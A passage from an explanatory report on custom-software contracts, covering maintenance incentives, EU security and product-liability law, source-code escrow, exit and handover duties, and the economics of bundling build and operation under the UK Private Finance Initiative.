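| Contractor maintains, paid by the hour | 76,000 | 216,000 |
| Contractor maintains, fixed fee for faults, hourly pay for changes | 52,000 | 192,000 |
| Contractor maintains, fixed fee for faults and changes | Loss of 140,000 | 0 |

The fee in the last row works in the example, since a contractor facing that loss would write sound code in the first place. In practice such a fee is hard to set because nobody knows in advance how often the tax law will change, so the contractor will add something for the risk. A buyer that pays nothing extra for changes will ask for too many, while the contractor will prefer to deliver as few as it can, as late as the contract allows. The incentive to write sound code also weakens as the agreement nears its end. In year five the contractor can put the new tax rates in with a quick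 patch, because whoever has the work in year six will have to tidy it up.

### Security updates and the Cyber Resilience Act

Legislators have begun to set duties that outlast an ordinary warranty. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, requires manufacturers to deal with security vulnerabilities throughout a support period. That period must reflect how long people will probably use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter, as with a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. Manufacturers must show buyers the end date, at least to the month, at the time of purchase.

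Under the Act, security updates must normally be free, but a manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a "tailor-made" product, meaning one fitted to a particular purpose for that customer. They can also agree to omit the secure default settings that other products need. The Act has no similar exception to the support period. The contractor behind a custom payroll system would therefore still have to provide updates for about five years, but it could charge for them under the contract. A buyer that wants free updates should check the contract for such a charge.

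The duty covers far less than a five-year fault warranty because it applies only to security problems, and a payroll system that miscalculates holiday pay isn't one. If half of the later repairs in the example concerned vulnerabilities and the contractor had to make them for free, they would add 10,000 to the 20,000 it already pays under a 12-month warranty. The contractor would still gain 30,000 by taking the shortcuts.

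An indirect effect could be larger. The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities in the components it built in, including those other people wrote, and replacing an old component in tangled code can be slow. A contractor that can't charge for this work bears part of the cost of its own badly structured code, which is the closest the Act comes to making anyone pay for poor maintainability.

Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or, for a company, up to 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A fine doesn't repair the buyer's system, and the buyer still needs a contract to claim its losses.

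As of December 2026, the Act's main duties are still a year away. They begin on 11 December 2027 and will cover a product already on the market by then only if somebody substantially modifies it later. The duty to report attacks began earlier, on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, and it also applies to older products. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a vulnerability that attackers are already using, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

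### The Product Liability Directive

The other new law concerns harm to people. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the manufacturer is liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. Source code alone counts as information, so it isn't a product. The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. That date comes from a May 2026 correction in the consolidated text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

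A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, so a ministry or a company can't claim for its own losses. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. They can't claim for the defective product itself, property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or financial loss alone.

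For the buyer in the example, this excludes the whole 200,000, because the buyer is an organisation, its loss is purely financial, and the money pays for repairs and changes to the defective product itself. Even a clerk paid a month late because of a payroll fault would have to rely on other law. Claims under a contract or a warranty are unaffected.

The Directive matters more if the software can hurt someone. If a contractor writes the program that controls a company's drug pumps and a fault injures a patient, the patient can claim against both the pump company and the contractor, and a liability cap in their contract doesn't affect the claim. The contract still applies between the two companies. A pump company that has paid the patient can try to recover the money from the contractor, unless the contractor was a small firm when it supplied the software and the pump company had agreed to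 waive that right.

The liability also lasts much longer than a warranty. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for some injuries that are slow to appear. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from a missing safety update it could have supplied. A contractor that stops updating the pumps when the 12-month warranty runs out therefore risks liability for years afterwards, whatever the maintenance agreement says.

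EU countries have to put the Directive into their own law, and some are further along than others. Germany published its new act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The act lets courts order suppliers and other third parties, as well as defendants, to hand over evidence, so a software contractor might have to produce its records in a case against its customer. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 to treat software as a product too. It is consulting until 14 January 2027 and expects to report late that year.

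## Source-code escrow, documentation and handover duties since the 1980s

Warranties and maintenance agreements only help while the contractor is in business and willing to do the work. If the contractor behind the ministry's payroll goes bankrupt, someone else has to enter next year's tax rates, and to do that they need the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Computers run a translated version called object code, which people can hardly read. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares object code to a finished meal and source code to the recipe.

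A buyer of custom software can avoid much of this problem by making the source code part of the delivery, along with the right to change it. But a contractor may build the system on a product it also sells to others, and it won't want competitors to see that product's code. It also earns money from maintenance that only it can do. Source-code escrow is a compromise in which the contractor deposits the code with a third party, who releases it to the buyer if specified events occur. Iron Mountain, an American records-storage company, claims to have created the industry in 1982.

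### How an escrow agreement works

The buyer, the contractor and the escrow agent all sign the escrow agreement. Escode, a large escrow agent, explains in *Software Escrow Agreements Explained* that the agreement sets out the release events, how the agent receives and stores deposits, and what the buyer may do with the material after a release. Some contractors instead keep a single "master" deposit for many customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *Contract Corner* (2014) that the release events in a master agreement may not match the ones the buyer negotiated in its own contract.

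The contractor then sends the agent the code, ideally with the instructions and tools for building the program from it. It has to do this again for each new version. If the payroll contractor makes only one deposit, at acceptance, and the agent releases the code in year four, the ministry gets a program with four-year-old tax rates.

NCC Group, a British escrow agent, had four release events in its standard contract, its operational director for escrow told Out-Law (2010). They were insolvency, a decision to stop trading, failure to carry out agreed maintenance, and the sale of the software rights to a company that didn't take over the escrow obligations in time. Bankruptcy was the main cause of releases at the end of the dot-com boom, but lack of support has since overtaken it, according to Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021). Often another company has bought the developer and dropped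 the product.

To get the code, the buyer sends the agent a request, and the agent asks the contractor whether it objects. If the contractor doesn't answer, the agent releases the code. If it objects, the agent leaves the dispute for others to settle. In Iron Mountain's *IDG research*, an interview about releases, a lawyer who works with the company explains that it generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge. The buyer therefore gets the code sooner when the contractor has vanished than when it objects. A contractor who insists that it is maintaining the payroll properly could delay the release for months, while the ministry still has to pay people every month.

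After a release, the buyer can normally use the code only to keep the software running for its own purposes, and must keep it confidential. The ministry has few programmers, so its contract should also let it show the code to an outside firm.

### Lubrizol and the bankrupt supplier

In 1982 Richmond Metal Finishers licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol. Richmond filed for bankruptcy the next year and asked to drop the licence, because it could sell the process on better terms without Lubrizol's rights. American law lets a bankrupt company reject a contract under which both sides still have duties, if doing so is a reasonable business decision.

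In *Lubrizol Enterprises, Inc. v. Richmond Metal Finishers, Inc.* (1985), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit allowed a bankrupt company to reject a contract that licensed a process to Lubrizol. Lubrizol could claim damages from the company, but it lost the right to use the process. The judges acknowledged that their ruling could have a "general chilling effect" on dealings with firms in financial difficulty. They left it to Congress to protect technology licensees, as it had already protected tenants.

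Software buyers faced the same danger, because software licences usually include continuing duties such as maintenance and confidentiality. Raymond quotes two lawyers who warned in 1988 that the trustee managing a bankrupt company's property might even demand the software back.

The US Congress responded that October with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a trustee rejects the licence, the licensee can keep its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy, for the rest of the contract and any extension it is entitled to. In return, it must keep paying royalties and can't deduct its losses from them. If the licensee asks in writing, the trustee must hand over material that the contract promised and must not stop the licensee from getting it from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

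The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988), gives source code as an example of such material. But the parties must have agreed on access before the bankruptcy, and the material must physically exist on the day of the filing. The ministry therefore can't use section 365(n) to get a guide to the payroll code if the contractor never wrote one.

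The trustee doesn't have to maintain the software either. If the ministry had been paying a single yearly fee for the licence and maintenance, it could end up arguing about how much it still owes, so the contract should price the two separately.

Another section of the Bankruptcy Code, 365(e), invalidates contract terms that change a party's rights solely because the other party has gone bankrupt. Yet in 1992 an American Bar Association committee published model terms that made a bankruptcy filing a release event. Raymond, writing in 2007, found it unclear which section would apply. He suggests tying the release instead to an event such as the trustee's rejection of the licence or a serious breach of the maintenance agreement.

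Buyers need to be careful about invoking even a well-drafted clause once the contractor has filed for bankruptcy. In a 1987 case that Raymond describes, a buyer cancelled a contract for computer equipment and software soon after the seller filed. The buyer had to pay punitive damages because it hadn't first asked the bankruptcy court for permission. The ministry should consult a bankruptcy lawyer before sending any notice.

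Courts have since moved away from *Lubrizol*. Brand, in *Sunbeam Products, Inc. v. Chicago American Manufacturing, LLC*, summarises another appeals court's ruling that a licensee can keep using licensed patents, copyrights and trademarks after rejection. The US Supreme Court took the same view in 2019 in a trademark case, *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*. But the right to keep using a program is of limited help to a buyer who can't change it, so a ministry with only object code still needs the source-code deposit.

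### Checking what is in the deposit

Nobody uses an escrow deposit until something goes wrong, so a missing file can go unnoticed for years. Escrow agents therefore sell verification, in which they test the deposit. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* describes five checks, from inspecting the files to building a working copy of the system.

| Check | What the agent does | What the deposit could still lack |
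|---|---|---|
| File list | Opens the files and scans them for viruses | Whole parts of the program |
| Level 1, inventory | Lists the contents and the tools needed to build the program | Build instructions that work |
| Level 2, compile | Rebuilds the program from the deposit | The version that the buyer runs |
| Level 3, binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt program with the buyer's copy | Settings that the program needs in live use |
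| Level 4, full usability | Runs test scripts on the rebuilt program in a copy of the live environment | Code that people can easily change |

"Verified" can refer to any of these. ITWeb's *Your source code is in escrow* advises managers who see "protected by escrow" in a list of risks to ask which scenario the escrow protects against and what evidence supports the claim.

The available figures suggest that most deposits are incomplete, but they come from a company that sold verification. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) put the share of incomplete deposits at 66 percent and said that 92 percent needed further input from programmers. Its *Enterprise escrow best practices report* says that over 76 percent of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete, and an Iron Mountain product profile gives 80 to 90 percent. These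 figures may overstate the problem, because customers who order an analysis may already have doubts about their deposit, and a deposit missing one instruction may count the same as one missing half the program.

The commercial interest in verification is large. NCC Group later bought Iron Mountain's escrow business, and its escrow arm, Escode, earned £33.2 million in the six months to September 2025, of which £12.2 million came from verification, according to NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025*. The claim that many deposits are incomplete is still believable, because a contractor gains nothing from spending an extra day on a good one. A buyer can change that by requiring the contractor to pay for verification if the deposit fails it, a term included in Overly and Karlyn's checklist in *Source Code Escrow Agreements*.

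### Is escrow worth paying for?

Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, argued that buyers may not need escrow. He pointed to how rarely escrow agents release code, how long the protected software lasts, and the move towards open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. He also criticised the agents' terms on confidentiality, liability and indemnity.

He seems to have been right that releases are rare. NCC's escrow director told Out-Law in 2008 that the company made "no more than about 50 a year" from 8,000 agreements, or about one in 160. NCC then reported a 150 percent rise in releases in 2009, during the recession. If it made 50 releases in 2008 and still had 8,000 agreements in 2009, that rise meant about 125 releases, or one for every 64 agreements.

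A buyer might still pay for protection against a rare event. Suppose, using invented figures, that escrow costs the ministry 2,000 a year and that losing its contractor would cost it 300,000 less if it had the source code. Escrow would then be worth about 1,900 a year at NCC's 2008 rate and about 4,700 at the 2009 rate. The ministry would roughly break even in a normal year, but not if the deposit had only an even chance of being usable. This suggests that escrow makes sense mainly for systems that would be very expensive to replace.

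Large British companies seem to use escrow selectively. Out-Law reported NCC's finding that 189 of the FTSE-350 companies had escrow agreements, but that most of the 189 covered only a small percentage of their software. NCC presented this as a gap in their protection, though covering only some software may be sensible.

Counting releases also misses some of escrow's benefit. Raymond notes that buyers use escrow as leverage when they are unhappy with a supplier's support. A contractor has a reason to respond to support requests if it knows that the ministry could take the code and hire somebody else, though the threat is weaker if the contractor knows the deposited code doesn't build.

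Mezrich's other two arguments are less convincing for custom systems. An escrow agreement may not be worthwhile for software that is soon retired, but outsourced applications often stay in use for many years, as Franco and colleagues' estimate suggests. Open-source components have made part of a typical program freely available, but the ministry's pay rules are in the part the contractor wrote.

### Hosted software

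When Mezrich wrote, a customer usually ran the program on its own computers. If the supplier went bankrupt, the program kept working, and the customer had time to find programmers who could change it. Hosted software and the customer's data are on servers that the supplier runs or rents. If the supplier stops paying its hosting bill, the customer can lose access to a system such as payroll the same day.

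The deposit then has to contain more than code. techUK (2024) includes databases, documentation and deployment scripts (programs that set up the software on a server). The ministry would also need a recent copy of its own data and either the passwords to the hosting account or somewhere else to run the system. For hosted AI systems, ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, which promotes escrow, adds the trained model and the prompts and settings that adapt it to the customer.

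Speed also matters more. If the ministry waits three weeks for a release and then spends two more setting up the system, it will miss at least one payday. A buyer of a critical hosted service therefore needs a way to keep the existing servers running in the meantime, such as a right to pay the hosting company directly.

### Code that only its authors understand

In the shortcuts example, escrow recovers none of the buyer's 200,000. The contractor is still in business and does what the contract requires, so no release event occurs. If one did occur, the ministry would receive a program with the tax rule copied into forty places. That program would pass all five of Iron Mountain's checks, because tangled code can still compile and run.

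A new team would also have to understand the code. FindLaw's *Revisiting Key Provisions in Software and Outsourcing Agreements* calls the protection of escrow "somewhat illusory" when a release gives the buyer hundreds of pages of program listings and no easy way to find the faulty lines. It recommends also depositing design documents, test programs and maintenance tools, along with the names and addresses of the programmers. The contract must then allow the buyer to hire those programmers. When its software supplier ran out of money, a publishing company in Iron Mountain's interview got the source code from escrow and hired the supplier's engineers to continue the work.

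A buyer can't count on finding the programmers later, so it should have them write down what they know while they are still on the job. Since acceptance tests give a team no reason to write such notes, the buyer can make the documentation a deliverable with its own price and test. The ministry might hold back 30,000 of its 500,000 until a programmer from outside the contractor's team has rebuilt the payroll software from the notes and made a small change within two days. It should choose the change after delivery, so that the contractor can't prepare for it.

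Unlike escrow, this test gives the buyer some information about maintainability. An outsider who has to find forty copies of the tax rule may well miss the deadline. But holding back 30,000 is not enough to prevent the shortcuts. Even if the test always caught them, the contractor would still keep 30,000 of the 60,000 it saved. The ministry would have to hold back more than 60,000 and trust a test that depends partly on the outside programmer's skill.

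Documentation also goes out of date. If the contractor changes the program in year two without updating the notes, the notes could mislead the next team. Each paid change should therefore include an update to the notes.

### Leaving a supplier who is still there

When buyers change supplier, the old supplier is usually still in business, so they need its cooperation more than they need escrow. Transition assistance is the outgoing supplier's duty to help move the work to the buyer or a new supplier, as in the Post Office's 2026 transfer of Horizon.

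The buyer should agree the price of this help at the start. Suppose a new supplier would spend 120,000 working out the payroll code without help, but only 40,000 with 200 hours of help from the old contractor's programmers. The help is worth 80,000 to the ministry, so the old contractor could ask for nearly that much if no price had been agreed. At an agreed rate of 100 an hour, it would get 20,000. Without an agreed price, the contractor also gains from code that nobody else understands, because its help is then worth more.

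An hourly rate doesn't remove that incentive completely, since the contractor can bill more hours for explaining tangled code. A fixed price for the whole handover, agreed before programming starts, would make the contractor pay for the extra hours. The contract would also need to define a finished handover by its result, because otherwise the contractor could meet the duty by sending one junior programmer for an afternoon.

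For a payroll, the required result of the handover might be that the new team has run it alone. In the first month, the new team watches the old one. In the second, it does the work while the old team watches, and in the third it works alone with the old team on call. If none of those months includes the end of the tax year, the old team should also be available for the first year-end calculation.

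An exit plan lists in advance the data, accounts and licences to transfer, and who does what by when. The best time to write one is before the buyer signs the main contract, when the contractor is still trying to win the work.

### Exit duties in European law

The European Union has made some of these arrangements compulsory. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. A firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have an exit plan and test it sufficiently. Its contract must include an adequate transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere. Contracts for all technology services must also guarantee the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract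 ends.

The Act covers ongoing services, so a program that a contractor delivers once and never supports may fall outside it. A ministry could copy these terms into its own contract, even though it isn't a financial firm.

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, protects customers of cloud and other hosted services in every industry. Under the text the EU adopted in 2023, a provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. During that time it must give reasonable help and keep the service running, and the customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for switching.

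The ban on charges doesn't apply to a service that the provider built mainly for one customer and doesn't offer widely, so a contractor that hosts a custom payroll program could still charge the ministry for the move. The data a customer can take also excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. The ministry would get its staff records and pay histories, but if the contractor owned the program, the ministry would have no right under the Data Act to the code that calculates the pay.

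## One contract to build and operate: private finance from 1992 and its end for UK government IT in 2003

Bundling means hiring one contractor both to build a system and to operate it long term. A ministry has less need of a handover if the contractor that writes its payroll system must also run it for the next ten years. If the contractor's fixed fee includes changes, it pays for the extra work its own tangled code causes, as it would under a maintenance agreement with such a fee.

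British governments tried this on a large scale from 1992 under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI). POST's *Government IT projects* (2003), a report from Parliament's science and technology office, explains that a private company designed, built, financed and operated a hospital, road or computer system, and the government paid it throughout the contract. Payments began only when the asset was complete and in service. The government described the service it wanted and left much of the design to the company.

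### Hart's model of bundling

In *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003), the economist Oliver Hart works out when bundling should help. He imagines a government that wants a prison. The builder can spend money on it in two ways that the contract can't control, because nobody could prove in court how much the builder had spent on either.

Hart uses *i* for spending that makes the prison both better and cheaper to run, such as spending on a more pleasant, airier building. He uses *e* for spending that makes the prison cheaper to run but worse. His example is an electric fence that lets the operator hire fewer guards, though the government may have wanted a different sort of prison. In the ministry's payroll, *i* could be spending on giving the program a clear structure, and *e* could be spending on a feature that automatically closes clerks' questions after a week, so the contractor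 needs fewer helpline staff.

The benefit of the service, *B*, and the cost of running it, *C*, are then:

B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e)

C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and running cost if the builder spends nothing extra. β(i) is the improvement in service from the good kind of spending, and b(e) is the harm from the bad kind. γ(i) and c(e) are the savings in running costs. Each further pound of spending saves less than the one before.

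The best outcome for everyone together maximizes B − C − i − e. The builder should therefore spend on *i* until the last pound brings one pound of better service and lower running costs combined, or β′(i) + γ′(i) = 1. It should spend nothing on *e*, because Hart assumes that even the first pound saves too little to cover its cost and the harm to the service.

If the government hires a builder and later a separate operator, the builder receives a price P₀ and keeps P₀ − i − e, so it earns the most by setting both i and e to zero. The government avoids the electric fence but also goes without the airy building.

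If one contractor builds and operates the system for a price P, it keeps P − C − *i* − *e*. It now gains from anything that lowers running costs, so it spends on both *i* and *e* until the last pound spent on each saves a pound, or γ′(*i*) = 1 and c′(*e*) = 1. It still spends too little on *i*, because it ignores the improvement in service that *i* brings, and too much on *e*, because it ignores the harm that *e* causes.

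Bundling therefore wins if the good that the contractor does with *i* exceeds the damage it does with *e*. With every effect measured from zero spending, the condition is:

β(i) + γ(i) − i > b(e) + e − c(e)

The payroll example can show how this works. The cost of clear structure and the five-year saving come from the shortcuts example, and the other figures are invented.

| | Clear structure (*i*) | Closing questions automatically (*e*) |
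|---|---|---|
| Contractor spends | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Running costs fall by | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Value of the service to the ministry | Rises by 30,000 | Falls by 90,000 |
| Overall effect | Gain of 170,000 | Loss of 50,000 |

A contractor that bears the running costs does both, and the two sides together are 120,000 better off than under separate contracts. In Hart's model, the ministry gets that gain because competing bidders lower their prices until they just cover their costs. If the clerks' unanswered questions cost the ministry more than 210,000, separate contracts would be better.

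The ministry would do better still if its contract said that only a clerk may close a question. This reasoning leads to Hart's conclusion that bundling is good when the buyer can specify the service well but not the building, and separate contracts are good when the reverse is true. He tentatively suggests that prisons and schools suit separate contracts. Hospitals may suit bundling, because measuring how well patients are treated could be easier than describing a very complex building.

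Custom software fits neither case well. The buyer can't easily specify sound code, which is a reason to bundle. But a bundled contract depends on the buyer specifying what it will need from the software in eight years' time, which it often can't do.

Hart also considers keeping the contracts separate and tying the builder's pay to the price the operator later charges. In software, the ministry might pay the programmers less if bids for maintenance came in high. Hart thinks a court may be unable to verify the operator's price. The maintenance bids would also depend on how many changes the ministry was planning.

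Governments like bundled contracts partly because they can describe the service and leave out the details of the building, which saves drafting. He warns that the builder may then have more room to skimp on *i*, and that this could outweigh its new incentive to spend. A ministry that bundles its payroll should therefore keep whatever design standards and code reviews it would otherwise have demanded.

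### Ownership, side effects and changing needs

Hart's model stops when the operating contract ends, so who owns the prison afterwards makes no difference in it. Bennett and Iossa, who independently developed a similar model, examined how ownership affects the choice between bundled and separate contracts, according to Kusterer's dissertation review of this literature. If the payroll contractor keeps the code and can sell it to other ministries, it has a reason to keep the code's structure clear even in the last year, but the ministry then depends more on the contractor.

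In *'Build It or Not'*, Martimort and Pouyet drop the assumption that better building always lowers running costs. One firm should build and operate the system if better building does lower those costs. If a better design raises them, the buyer should use separate firms, because a single firm would avoid that design. A payroll system that lets every employee query a payslip online might be an example, since more people would contact the helpline. When nobody can describe the asset's quality in advance, Martimort and Pouyet find that using one firm is better if good building lowers running costs and the private benefits of owning the asset are small.

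Other economists have also considered that the buyer's needs may change during the contract, which matters a great deal for software. *The Simple Microeconomics of Public-Private Partnerships* (Iossa and Martimort, 2015) discusses a trade-off between incentives and flexibility. A price fixed for ten years gives the contractor a strong reason to keep its costs down, but makes it harder for the buyer to ask for something different in year four.

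The contractor may also know much more than the buyer about what a change will cost. If it knows that a new pay scheme would take two weeks to program, it can quote for six. *Public-private Partnerships Versus Traditional Procurement*, a theoretical paper by Hoppe and Schmitz, shows that bundling affects a contractor's incentives to find out such costs and to innovate. The government's preferred arrangement can depend on how valuable the later changes might be. Schmitz adds that a government more closely involved in managing a bundled project may be able to discover the contractor's costs, which can strengthen or weaken the case for bundling.

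### A laboratory test

Real projects differ in so many ways that the effect of bundling is hard to isolate. Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz (2013), in *Public-Private Partnerships versus Traditional Procurement*, therefore tested Hart's predictions in a laboratory experiment. The builder chose a high or low level of each kind of spending. In one version a single contractor built and operated the facility, and in the other separate contractors did so. The amounts at stake made encouraging *i* more important than preventing *e*, so the theory predicted that bundling would do better.

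Kusterer reports that participants in the bundled version chose the high level of both kinds of spending significantly more often. The total gain to all parties was also significantly larger, even though the contractors also did more of the harmful spending.

This is good evidence that people respond to the incentive as Hart described. It is weaker evidence on whether a buyer should bundle, because the experimenters chose amounts that favoured bundling, whereas a ministry has to guess them. The experiment also did not include the problem of writing a contract for a service that will change.

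Two further versions of the experiment tested subcontracting. If the builder is the main contractor and hires an operator, it has to cover the operator's costs, so it still gains by lowering them. If the operator is the main contractor and buys the building for an agreed price, the builder has no reason to care about running costs. Hart had treated the two arrangements as interchangeable, but the experimenters predicted that the second would work no better than separate contracts. The participants mostly behaved as predicted.

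A ministry should therefore ask who will employ the programmers. A large company could win a ten-year payroll contract, then pay a small firm a fixed price for the code once it passes its tests. The small firm would have the same reason to take shortcuts as before. The large company might be better than the ministry at spotting those shortcuts, but the bundled contract alone wouldn't prevent them.

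### The last years of the contract

The contractor's incentive to keep the code sound weakens towards the end of the contract, as it does under a maintenance agreement. In 2008 FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, published a standard contract for design-build-operate projects that tries to deal with the same problem in physical plant such as pumps and pipes. The buyer finances construction, and the contractor then runs the plant, normally for 20 years.

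The parties agree in advance which equipment will need replacing during those years and set up an asset replacement fund to pay for it. About two years before the end, they inspect the plant together and list the work the contractor must do before handing it back. The buyer also holds back part of the operating payments as security for maintenance.

Some of this would suit software. Code doesn't wear out, but the databases and components it relies on go out of support. A fund could pay for replacing them on agreed dates. The ministry could also repeat the outside programmer's timed test in year eight. If the changes took longer than an agreed limit, the contractor would have two years to improve the code. The limit would be harder to set than a standard for a pump, because a pump's maker can say how much water it should move.

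### How the Private Finance Initiative performed for buildings

By 2003 the British government had 451 PFI projects in operation. HM Treasury's *PFI* (2003), a review of the programme, examined 61 of them, including hospitals, prisons, schools, roads and military buildings. Contractors had finished 88 percent on time or early. The price to the government had changed after signing in only a fifth of the projects, always because the government had changed its requirements. Earlier research on government construction outside PFI had found 70 percent of projects late and 73 percent over budget.

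The comparison favours bundling, but the payment rule could explain much of the difference. A company that gets no money until the hospital opens has a strong reason to open it on time, whether or not the company will run it afterwards. The figures also cover the part of the job that is easiest to measure.

The case for bundling depends on what happens over the following decades. The Treasury admitted it was too early to judge this because the contracts lasted up to thirty years and all the projects were in their early years. It could only ask the public managers in charge for their opinions. About three quarters said the contractor was performing as expected or better, and 24 percent said it was doing worse. The Treasury was also responsible for the policy it was judging.

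More than 25 years after private finance began, there was little evidence on whether contractors who had to maintain their buildings had built them better. In 2018 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that data on the benefits of private finance was still lacking, although more than 700 deals were by then in operation. That October the government announced that it would sign no new deals. In 2020 the auditors examined contracts nearing their end and warned that public bodies needed to know more about the condition of the assets they would take back.

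Private finance also made these contracts expensive to arrange. The Treasury found that projects worth less than £20 million took about two and a half years to procure, roughly as long as much larger ones, and that the costs of lawyers, advisers and lenders didn't shrink in proportion to project size. It proposed a general presumption against PFI for small projects. A payroll system costing 500,000 is far too small for such a deal, but a buyer can have one firm build and run a system without involving outside lenders.

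### Why the Treasury gave up PFI for IT

The Treasury studied IT projects separately and on a smaller scale. It approached 16 operating projects and got full responses from 11. Three quarters met or exceeded their users' expectations, but only 22 percent were delivering at least 80 percent of the benefits their managers had set out to achieve. The Treasury called this good by IT industry standards, though it fell short of the large improvement in performance the government had wanted.

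Of the more successful projects, 54 percent had renegotiated their contracts after signing to get looser specifications and more flexibility. The Treasury took this as a sign that IT projects did better when they moved away from the PFI model. The evidence is weak, because the sample was so small that one different answer could have turned the majority into a minority. The review also has no matching figure for the less successful projects, so it does not show whether renegotiation was more common among the successful ones.

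The Treasury's other reasons are more persuasive. Technology and departments' needs changed so quickly that departments couldn't define what they would want over a long contract. POST reports that in many IT projects most changes to requirements come after the system is in use, as the organisation changes how it works. A British Computer Society study found that three quarters of IT project managers had never known a project to be delivered to its original specification.

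IT systems are also tied closely to the rest of the buyer's work. The contractor is clearly responsible if a hospital's roof leaks, but if staff are paid late, the cause might be the payroll program, another supplier's staff database or a clerk who entered the hours too late. The contractor can't sensibly accept a fixed price for a service that depends on things it doesn't control.

Replacing a failing contractor was difficult, and sometimes impossible in time, because a new one would have to take over technology the old one owned. Departments therefore negotiated from a weak position when the service was poor. The Treasury said this problem had not arisen in the vast majority of other PFI projects.

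PFI projects in IT also lacked outside lenders. In most other PFI projects, lenders examined the plans before putting up money, and the Treasury credited this scrutiny with tighter contracts and less optimistic forecasts. IT suppliers usually had to finance the work themselves, sometimes for years before receiving any revenue, so smaller firms couldn't bid.

Economists disagree with the Treasury about how much this matters. Hart regards finance as a secondary issue, since a government can borrow and absorb risk more easily than almost anyone. *Risk allocation and the costs and benefits of public–private partnerships* (Iossa and Martimort, 2012) finds that private finance adds to the benefits of bundling only if the lenders have the expertise to assess the project's risks. A bank that can assess a bridge project may be unable to tell whether a payroll program is well structured, so IT projects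 might have gained little from outside lenders even if they had found some.

The Treasury also pointed out that the assets often made up less than a third of a typical IT project's cost over its life, and running costs made up most of the rest. Contracts typically lasted ten years, and the contractor had to replace equipment such as office computers at least once in that time. This weakens the case for using PFI to manage large construction risks. But it is an odd argument against bundling construction and operation in one contract, because the more a system costs to run, the more a buyer gains if the builder has a reason to make it cheap to run.

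The Treasury announced a presumption against using PFI for future IT projects. It planned to use several more flexible kinds of contract instead, and it told departments to build systems in stages. POST notes that small projects are easier to specify and much more likely to succeed, and mentions modules lasting less than 12 to 18 months. It also doubts that every system can be split, citing the National Insurance Recording System 2 (NIRS2), a PFI project with 65 million records.

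With smaller stages, the buyer doesn't have to predict what it will need in eight years, but the incentive that bundling was supposed to create is also weaker. A contractor responsible for a module for only 18 months has little reason to keep down the cost of changing it in year five.

### Libra and the limits of a fixed price

Libra, a PFI project to supply computers and a standard case-handling program to magistrates' courts in England and Wales, went wrong in a way the theory of bundling doesn't allow for. The supplier, ICL (later Fujitsu Services), was already in difficulty with another PFI project, which led to the Post Office's Horizon system. POST sets out how the price changed.

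| Date | Price | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | £146 million | | ICL submits the only bid |
| December 1998 | £184 million | 10.5 years | The parties sign the contract |
| May 2000 | £319 million | 14.5 years | They revise it |
| February 2002 | £400 million | | ICL proposes this price and the department refuses |
| July 2002 | £232 million | 8.5 years | They agree a new contract without the case-handling program |

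By July 2001 ICL was in breach of contract. The department could have ended the contract and sued, but it decided that this would severely disrupt the courts and might provoke a counterclaim, so it negotiated. The original contract cost about £17.5 million a year for the whole system, including the case-handling program, while the last one cost about £27 million a year for the computers and networks alone. The department had to buy the case-handling program from another supplier.

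A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to control its costs only if the supplier expects to bear any losses. Many early PFI projects tried to pass as much risk as possible to the supplier, but POST points out that the wider risk of having no working service always stays with the department. A supplier that knows this can expect help if its losses become large enough. In the shortcuts example, a supplier responsible for all faults and changes would still take the shortcuts if it thought there was more than a 70 percent chance that the buyer would cover the extra 200,000.

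ICL's early bid for Libra may simply have been far too low, and the case doesn't establish that ICL took shortcuts in its code. It does show that a buyer of a bundled system needs a credible alternative, such as a usable copy of the source code and another supplier that could take over. Without one, the buyer can't hold the supplier to the agreed price. The National Audit Office said afterwards that having only one bidder should also have been a warning.

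### How many changes the fixed fee has to cover

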